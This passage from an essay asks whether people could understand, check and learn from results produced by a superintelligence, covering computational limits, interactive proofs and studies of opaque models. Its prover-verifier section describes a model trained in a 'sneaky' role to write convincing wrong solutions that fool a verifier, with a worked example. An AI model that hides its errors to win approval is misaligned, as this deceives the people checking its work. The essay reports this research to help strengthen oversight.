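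Deutsch considers two things that Rees might mean. One is that human brains are too slow or have too little memory, in which case people can make up the shortfall with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. The other is that brains lack some capacity that no amount of speed and memory could replace. Deutsch thinks there is no such capacity, because brains are already universal computers, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. With enough extra memory, for example, a laptop could run all the same programs as a supercomputer, only more slowly. Deutsch therefore likens claiming that a truth has an explanation people could never grasp to appealing to the supernatural.

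The computer science is sound, but it concerns carrying out computations, and understanding requires more. With unlimited paper and time, a person could work out an AlphaFold prediction by hand, multiplication by multiplication, and still be unable to say why the network produced that structure. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* similarly objects that computational universality leaves out something important about understanding. The commenter adds that a universal machine needs unlimited memory and must be able to run any program. Nobody can wipe a brain and load a different mind into it, so some inborn structure may constrain people forever.

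Deutsch therefore needs another premise, which he believes, that people can acquire any form of understanding by learning. In his view, people create explanations by making guesses and criticising them, and they can criticise even the ideas they were born with. Relativity is a good example. People have overcome some of their inborn ideas, but that doesn't prove they could overcome all of them.

If all people are universal explainers, any of them should be able to understand whatever the cleverest can. Deutsch's interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast doubted this. He cited a survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, said that people at this level cannot do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. The survey doesn't refute Deutsch, because it measured what people had learned, not what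 they could learn with unlimited teaching, but it does show that his claim goes far beyond anything anyone has observed.

### What fits into a human life

The interviewer also questioned whether people can easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. If they can't, Deutsch's argument depends heavily on the word "unlimited", as the first published proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. A person who spent ten seconds on each of its 17 million lines would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 years at 2,000 working hours a year, just to read it. They would still have to work out how the lines fit together, after forgetting most of the early ones.

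A 40-year career has 80,000 working hours, enough to read about 29 million lines at the same speed. One person could read the Riemann library in that time, but not a library twice as long. A library a thousand times as long would take one person 24,000 working years. A team of a thousand could divide it up and finish in 24 years, but each member would have read only a thousandth of it.

Strictly speaking, humans could understand all of these proofs, because an immortal reader could finish them. Whether understanding is possible in this sense matters to philosophers who want to know if human minds differ in kind from other minds. It matters much less to a doctor deciding whether to trust a treatment, because an explanation that takes 24,000 years to understand is no more use to the doctor than one that is impossible to understand.

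Deutsch could answer that people will use technology to live longer and think faster. They might, but his claim becomes less interesting the more tools it allows. If an implant that rebuilds how a person forms concepts counts as a tool, almost nothing is beyond human understanding, and Chomsky could say the same of a rat that had been altered to do mathematics.

The length of one explanation is a poor measure of how long understanding has to take. At ten seconds a line, a reader with the same speed and memory as before could read the shortened, 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof in 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. Logicians have long known that adding the right concept can shorten a proof far more than this.

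### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example of a simple argument whose proof is either a page or two long or too long for the universe to hold. In ordinary notation, it has five premises about whole numbers:

1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has a certain property, D.
5. If a number x has D, then so does x + 1.

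The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This looks obvious, because 1 has the property, so 2 has it, and so on up to f(5, 5), but f(5, 5) is enormous. The first two premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x. The third then makes f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of just five twos has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is much larger than f(4, 4).

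First-order logic, the standard logic of textbooks, allows statements about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. Ketland (2025) verified the short proof by computer in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. In a message about the project, Ketland explains that a proof in first-order logic roughly has to reduce f(5, 5) to 1 followed by the right number of steps upward. The number of steps is at least a tower of 65,536 twos, so no person or machine could write the first-order proof down.

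Second-order logic does allow statements about all sets of numbers, and this makes a new concept available. Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Call a number *reachable* if it belongs to every inductive set. The proof then goes as follows:

- The number 1 is reachable, and if x is reachable then so is x + 1. So 5 is reachable.
- By premises 4 and 5, the numbers with property D form an inductive set. Every reachable number therefore has D, and it is enough to show that f(5, 5) is reachable.
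- Call n *safe* if f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The number 1 is safe, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is two more than the one before.
- If n is safe, then n + 1 is safe too. Its first value, f(n + 1, 1), is 2, which is reachable. If f(n + 1, x) is reachable, then f(n + 1, x + 1) is also reachable, because premise 3 obtains it by applying f(n, ·) to a reachable number, and n is safe.
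- The safe numbers therefore form an inductive set, which contains 5. Since 5 is both safe and reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable, so it has D.

Anyone who follows this can also answer questions about changed conditions. For example, f(6, 6) must also have D for the same reason. If D did not pass from 1,000 to 1,001, the argument would fail. The impossible proof would not have made this any clearer, even if someone could have read it.

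A mind that could think only in first-order logic could prove the conclusion in principle, since every step is available to it, but never in practice. Deutsch's kind of possibility would be no use to it. If it could learn the concept of a reachable number, it could prove the conclusion in a few minutes.

Finding the right concept may be the hard part. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) had a computer prove Boolos's conclusion automatically, but only after people had worked out one or two suitable definitions. A superintelligence that was good at inventing such definitions could make its discoveries much easier for people to follow. The reported half-page proof of the quasi-Riemann result may be an example.

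### What Gödel's theorem adds

Boolos's example illustrates something Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936. Logicians can arrange systems of arithmetic in a series. The first allows statements about numbers, the next adds sets of numbers, the one after that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's speed-up theorem, as Ketland states it, applies to any two neighbouring systems and any rule that a computer could use to turn one number into a larger one, such as raising 2 to the power of that number. For infinitely many theorems, if the shortest proof in the stronger system has length *l*, the shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than the rule's result for *l*. With the powers-of-2 rule, a theorem with a proof of length 1,000 in the stronger system could have no proof shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, in the weaker one.

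Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, and people aren't confined to one. Logicians can define the whole series of systems in a few sentences, and mathematicians can move to a stronger one whenever they find it useful. A superintelligence therefore wouldn't leave people with the impossibly long proofs just by working in a stronger system. The theorem also doesn't show that every long proof has a short counterpart, and Boolos chose his example because it has one.

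In any formal system strong enough to include ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only astronomically long proofs. If a computer could calculate, from a statement's length, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for such systems, so some proofs must be longer than any limit a computer could calculate this way. Neither humans nor a superintelligence could write out the astronomically long proofs. A superintelligence could switch to a stronger system, but that system would also have short theorems with astronomically long proofs.

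### Limits that a superintelligence would share

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Most data cannot be shortened this way. There are 2ⁿ possible strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs with fewer than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 digits. Nearly all the others have no pattern that would make them noticeably shorter, and the shortest description of each is more or less a copy of it.

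A superintelligence could memorise a billion patternless digits, which a person could not, but it could not explain them any better than a person could. Similarly, neither a machine nor a doctor could explain a table of a billion unrelated disease risks. When information cannot be compressed into a shorter description, that limits what there is for any mind to understand.

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram describes a similar limit on prediction, which he calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can predict what it will do much faster than running it. His Rule 30 may be an example. It starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left neighbour is the only black cell of the three, or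 if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. The rule is simple, but the column of cells below the starting point looks random. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut to finding the colour of the column's millionth cell. For some other tasks, computer scientists have proved that no fast method exists.

A superintelligence might run Rule 30 a billion times faster than a person. But if the process is irreducible, there is no short reason why the millionth cell is black, so the superintelligence couldn't give one. A person could learn the whole rule in a minute and would then be able to explain the cell's color as well as the superintelligence could.

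These results also make it hard to show that a particular discovery has no simpler explanation. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove any particular string's complexity to lie. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a billion digits. A fairly short program could search the system's proofs for the first such string and print it, which contradicts the proof that no short program can print that string. An explanation is more than a compressed description, so the theorem doesn't apply to explanations directly. Still, it suggests that even if people had failed for a century to explain a superintelligence's result, they might have no way to prove that no simpler explanation exists.

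### The premises that each side still has to defend

A permanent limit on human understanding would require truths with an explanation that a superintelligence could grasp and a person could not. Patternless data don't qualify, because a superintelligence couldn't explain them either. The explanation would have to be too large for anyone to hold in mind and impossible to divide into parts that people could learn one at a time and then put together. Nobody has given an example. The comparison with animals makes it reasonable to suspect that such explanations exist, but animals never had language, mathematics or a teacher who could answer questions.

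Optimists must defend the opposite claim, that every explanation either divides into parts people can learn or becomes short enough with the right concepts. Boolos's inference, the shortened Riemann proof and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero are encouraging, but they are all cases in which people found a shorter or simpler version. Cases in which none exists would attract less attention. Deutsch must also show that a person who can carry out a computation can always come to understand it.

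The pessimists have the better argument if the question is about people with ordinary lifespans. There is no reason why every true explanation should be short enough to learn in 80,000 hours, and a superintelligence that worked for long enough would probably find some that take longer. Neither the philosophical arguments nor the theorems can settle whether these would include many results that people care about or would mostly be irregular details like the shape of a radio chip.

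## How people can check, use and learn from results they do not understand

If some explanations would take longer than a career to learn, people will sometimes have to decide whether to rely on a result without knowing why it holds, as doctors already do when they prescribe metformin. People need a way to check such results without understanding them, and for many kinds of result they have one.

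### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who wants to split 8,051 into two smaller factors could try the prime numbers in order. They would fail 22 times before reaching 83 and finding that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Anyone who receives the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust whoever found it. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer. No known program could factor a typical 600-digit product of two large primes on today's computers in a reasonable time, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

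A clinical trial can test a drug, and a laboratory measurement can test a predicted protein structure, but both are slow and expensive. Measuring a structure can take just as long when AlphaFold has already predicted it. Biologists could never measure all 200 million predicted structures, so they have to check a sample. If 6 percent of a large set of predictions were badly wrong, the chance of finding no bad ones in a random sample of 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 percent. A biologist who measures 50 at random and finds no bad ones therefore has good reason to think that fewer than 6 percent of the predictions are bad.

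Testing a sample of predictions supports conclusions only about the kind of case sampled. AlphaFold could pass this test on ordinary proteins and still fail on proteins that switch between two folds. The test also doesn't show which unmeasured predictions are bad, although AlphaFold's confidence score gives some guidance.

### Testing a claim about colour

Anyone can check the factors of a number. Checking is harder when the checker cannot perceive what is being checked. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a method for such cases called the interactive proof. A checker with limited abilities asks random questions of a far more capable prover, who may be lying.

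The usual illustration involves a colour-blind person and a friend who claims that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. To the colour-blind person they look identical. (Mathew (2011) uses two apples.) The test goes like this:

1. The colour-blind person shows the friend one ball, then hides both behind their back.
2. They secretly toss a coin to decide whether to switch the balls, and show one again.
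3. The friend has to say whether they switched.

The friend will be right every time if the balls differ in colour, but can only guess if they are identical, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be very confident that the balls differ, without learning which ball is red or what red looks like. People might be in the same position if a superintelligence gave them a result that depended on concepts they lacked.

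The test shows only that the friend can tell the balls apart. If one of them has a small scratch, the friend could pass with two red balls, so the colour-blind person first has to rule out differences other than colour. They also have to keep the coin tosses secret, because a friend who can see them could pass without looking at the balls.

*The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) describes a mathematical version of the test, which uses two networks of points joined by lines. Two networks count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that they are the same by handing over the relabelling. Trying every relabelling to show that they differ would take far too long, since 50 points can be relabelled in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks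 are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

Computer scientists have worked out which questions people could settle by this kind of cross-examination. Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited time, by questioning an all-powerful prover, can settle exactly the yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory could settle given unlimited time. "Limited" here means that the time or memory grows only moderately as the question gets longer. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the set of questions the checker can settle and PSPACE is the set the computer can settle. Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

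A checker can verify the answers to some extremely hard problems by questioning the solver. One such problem is who can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a large board, a perfect player might have to examine more lines of play than there are atoms in the universe. Yet such a player could convince a much slower checker of the result by answering a manageable number of questions.

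The method turns the claim about the game into a series of claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 values. If the checker compares them at a value picked at random from a million, a false claim that they are equal has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The checker learns who wins without getting any better at playing Hex.

The theorem does not mean that people could check everything a superintelligence told them. It assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, and even a superintelligence couldn't search every line of play on a huge board. It also covers only questions that calculation can settle. Whether a new drug is safe depends on what happens in people's bodies, so questioning the superintelligence cannot replace testing the drug.

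### Where checking fails

Some effects appear too late for a test to catch them. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who developed it in their teens and twenties. A trial that followed mothers and babies for a few years would have missed these cancers. If a superintelligence recommended changes to a crop, a climate or a financial system, any harms might take just as long to appear.

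Other questions have no agreed test. If a superintelligence recommended a constitution for a new country, people could not test several constitutions on the same population, and they would disagree about what counts as success. Even in mathematics, a proof checker covers only part of what people want to know. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Alex Kontorovich explains that journals assess whether a paper's mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. The proof checker Lean checks only correctness, so it would certify a statement as uninteresting as 17 + 18 = 35.

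A result can also pass a test that doesn't measure what matters. A drug might lower blood glucose, which is what the trial measured, without helping patients live longer. The search for gravitational-wave detector designs produced some that did well only at the frequencies in the simulation. This problem is likely to get worse as searches become more powerful, because a program that tries a billion candidates has more chances to find one that passes only because of a gap in the test.

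Understanding helps in all these cases. Someone who knows that a drug builds up in bone can look for bone damage before any patient breaks a hip. Someone who knows how a detector works can see that it will miss signals between two frequencies. Checking can therefore only partly replace understanding, and it is most reliable when the test closely resembles the conditions in which people will use the result.

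### Using an opaque model to generate ideas

People can use an opaque model's output without relying on it if they treat it as a suggestion. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) defends this practice using an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. An idea may come from anywhere, including a dream, as long as the evidence for it comes from somewhere else. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters only when scientists treat its output as a finding rather than as a guide to what to investigate.

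One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however someone bends or stretches it. Some are geometric and others algebraic, and nobody had established a connection between the two kinds. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from a knot's geometry. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing, so a connection probably existed.

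To find it, the team measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. Three of the geometric quantities mattered most. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke the conjecture, revised it and proved the result. For every hyperbolic knot K,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

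where σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is a volume and inj measures how much room there is at the narrowest part of the space around the knot. In other words, the slope can differ from twice the signature only by a limited amount, which depends on the geometry.

Looking inside the network gave the team an idea to test, but the proof doesn't mention the network. Duede points out that they could have found the important inputs without looking inside, by testing which combinations best predicted the signature. Anyone who doubts the theorem can read the proof, which would be equally sound if the network had been badly trained.

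Duede's other example is less clear-cut. Researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The network scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions.

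Duede says that the improved theory is justified by its own merits, such as its fit with physical principles and its better predictions. But the researchers chose these quantities because they matched the network's output, so if the network had learned a quirk of its data, the new theory could inherit it. Geophysicists therefore need to test the theory on earthquakes not used in training. A mathematical proof doesn't need this kind of test, because it can be checked without relying on the network.

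In a footnote, Duede gives protein folding as an example of the riskier use, in which scientists treat the network's output as a finding. He thinks a good record on test cases usually falls short of the justification that scientific fields demand. This seems too strict for AlphaFold's confident predictions about ordinary proteins, which have passed blind tests. His distinction is still useful, because the same prediction can be used either way. Andrei Lupas's group used an AlphaFold model to solve a structure it had been unable to solve for years, and it could check the model against its own experimental data. A company that chose a drug from a predicted structure without laboratory tests would be relying on the prediction alone.

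### Intellectual debt

Independently justifying an answer takes time and money, so people will be tempted to rely on the answer before they know why it is right. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, calls the result "intellectual debt" in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019). It resembles technical debt, which programmers take on when they write quick, untidy code that someone will have to fix later.

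Zittrain accepts that a single debt of this kind may be harmless, but he worries about many such debts accumulating and interacting. Any two drugs might interact badly, for example, and there are 45 possible pairs among ten drugs and 499,500 among a thousand. Pharmacologists who know how each drug works can predict which pairs are dangerous, but without that knowledge they have to test every pair or wait for patients to fall ill.

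Gaps in understanding can also add up when models depend on each other. Imagine a hospital where one unexplained model estimates each patient's risk, another uses the estimate to choose a dose, and a third uses the dose to predict the length of the stay. All three pass their tests. Then the supplier improves the first model, and its estimates shift slightly. Nobody knows why the old estimates led to good doses, so nobody can predict whether the new ones will. The hospital has to test the whole chain again, and it may not realise this until something goes wrong.

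Metformin shows that people can benefit greatly from a result for decades without fully understanding it. Doctors use the drug in much the same way from year to year, and they can measure its effect on each patient. Relying on an unexplained result is more dangerous when conditions change quickly or when many other results depend on it, so people should try to explain results in those situations first.

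Carter proposes building forums where people can store and question AI-generated findings, and AI systems that specialise in explaining results instead of discovering them. He calls this a "translation layer" between human and AI science. The nearest existing models are preprint servers and databases such as UniProt, the main catalogue of protein sequences, but nobody designed them for research at this speed. A database that recorded which results depend on which would be especially helpful for supplying missing explanations, because it would show which ones matter most. Carter says less about how to check that a translation is accurate.

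### Three ways AI can help people understand

Scientists have some experience of turning a computer's output into an explanation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of accounts from researchers who gained new ideas with a computer's help, and describes three roles a machine can play.

First, a computer can serve as a computational microscope, which lets scientists see things that experiments cannot show. For example, researchers simulated the motion of the spike protein that the COVID-19 virus uses to enter cells. They found that the sugar molecules on the protein's surface, which people had seen mainly as a shield, had other functions too. Biologists can now apply this idea to similar proteins without running a new simulation.

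Machines can also give scientists new ideas. One program searched for the most stable arrangement of ammonia under very high pressure. Researchers expected densely packed ammonia molecules, each with one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, but the program found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers realised that each molecule in one layer had given a hydrogen nucleus to a molecule in the other. The result was surprising but easy to learn from, because this is an ordinary reaction between acids and bases. Spontaneous ionisation has since become a general principle that chemists can apply to other materials under pressure.

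In both roles, a person has to turn the output into understanding. In the third role, agent of understanding, the machine itself grasps a new idea and applies it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in 2022. They classed AlphaFold as an oracle, which could help people reach new understanding but did not supply any directly.

Krenn and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a teacher, human or machine, understands a theory. The teacher explains the theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a range of situations, the teacher has understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine with real understanding should always be able to pass it on, even if it is far ahead of today's experts. If they are right, humans can come to understand any result that a machine understands.

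They state this as a belief and do not argue for it. Their test is also meant only as a sufficient condition for understanding. A machine that passes has understood something and can teach it, but failure is inconclusive because a machine that understood something unteachable would fail too. The test therefore can't settle whether everything can be taught.

Carter doubts that people will keep a part in scientific discovery for long, because he expects AI scientists to outgrow their human partners as chess programs did. In a 2005 chess tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. Within about a dozen years, AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner added nothing. But his comparison is about finding the best move. If the aim is for people to understand something, a machine can't do the understanding for them, however little they contribute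 to the discovery.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model's reasoning easier for people to check. The OpenAI researchers used school arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are far weaker than those of 2026, but the experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that correctness and clarity can conflict.

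OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a model trained with a reward for correct answers only. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The team gave solutions from different stages of training to 75 people, who had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. The rest made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

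The team's remedy resembles an interactive proof. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. The team rewards the prover in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, the team trains a new verifier on the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, so old tricks stop working. The helpful prover gradually learns to write solutions that even a weak verifier can tell apart from convincing wrong ones.

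People also found these solutions easier to judge, although only a small model had served as the reader in training. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original had. But it improved only about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the model trained for correctness alone.

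When the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in training, the prover's solutions became nonsense. A verifier equal in size to the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. If the same is true of stronger systems, a person too far behind a superintelligence may be a poor judge to train it against, and developers might need a series of readers of intermediate ability.

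The experiment is also weak evidence about results that nobody understands. Most adults could have solved the problems with more time. The training relied on known answers, which would not be available for a superintelligence's discoveries. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether people could spot errors, which is a narrower skill than explaining why a result holds.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell partly because one model had to find the answer and explain it at the same time. Kim and Lee instead trained one model to solve problems as accurately as possible, then trained a second, the "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller model could check. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9 percent. A model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's got 22.3 percent.

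This is a promising way to get the answer first and the explanation later, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also suggest that the older method may have done badly partly because its model had no room to reason before writing its solution. The translator only has to keep the solver's final answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver found that answer. This is a problem only if someone wants to know what the solver was doing rather than why the answer is right.

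Improvements in recent models have not automatically made their reasoning clearer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models on three tasks, and tests whether a weaker model can finish the task when given part of the reasoning. Reasoning from the highest-performing models was among the least useful to the weaker models. The result may not apply to human readers, but it suggests that developers who want clear reasoning will have to aim for it specifically.

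### When a clear explanation is wrong

The sneaky prover shows that a clear solution can still be wrong. In one of its later solutions, two people split the cost of paint for rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. The paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution explains each step clearly, and its method is sensible, but it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each person should pay $100, when they need only three gallons and should pay $75 each.

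In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as its training went on. The evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and they saw the solutions in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Still, rewarding a system for convincing people gives it an incentive to make its mistakes hard to see. Krenn and colleagues' test would not catch such mistakes, since they set aside whether the teacher's explanation is true.

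An explanation can also be true but too simple. Suppose a superintelligence has found a complicated rule for choosing a drug's dose, and a doctor asks why the rule works. The system answers that older patients need less. This fits nearly every case the doctor has seen, but the real reason is that the kidneys clear the drug from the body, and older patients tend to have weaker kidneys. If the doctor relies on this answer, they will give too little to a healthy 75-year-old and too much to a 30-year-old with kidney disease. The answer is easy to remember, and the doctor would probably feel that it explained the rule.

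In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand the world better than they do. Scientists may mistake an AI system's ability to predict something for their own understanding of it. They may think they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also assume a system is neutral when its data and designers have given it a point of view. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce more research while understanding less of what they study.

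Their paper argues from earlier research rather than from an experiment, but later studies have measured parts of the problem. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares several kinds of written reasoning, including DeepSeek R1's original reasoning and explanations written afterwards. Models learned most from R1's original reasoning, but people rated it the hardest to understand and the most frustrating. They found the later explanations easier to follow and rated them as more faithful. But readers' impressions are poor evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation written afterwards can read well without matching the original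 reasoning.

The best way to guard against a wrong explanation is to use it to predict something new and check the prediction. The doctor could compare patients of the same age with different kidney function, and would soon find that age was the wrong reason. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions took a similar test when they had to solve new puzzles without help.
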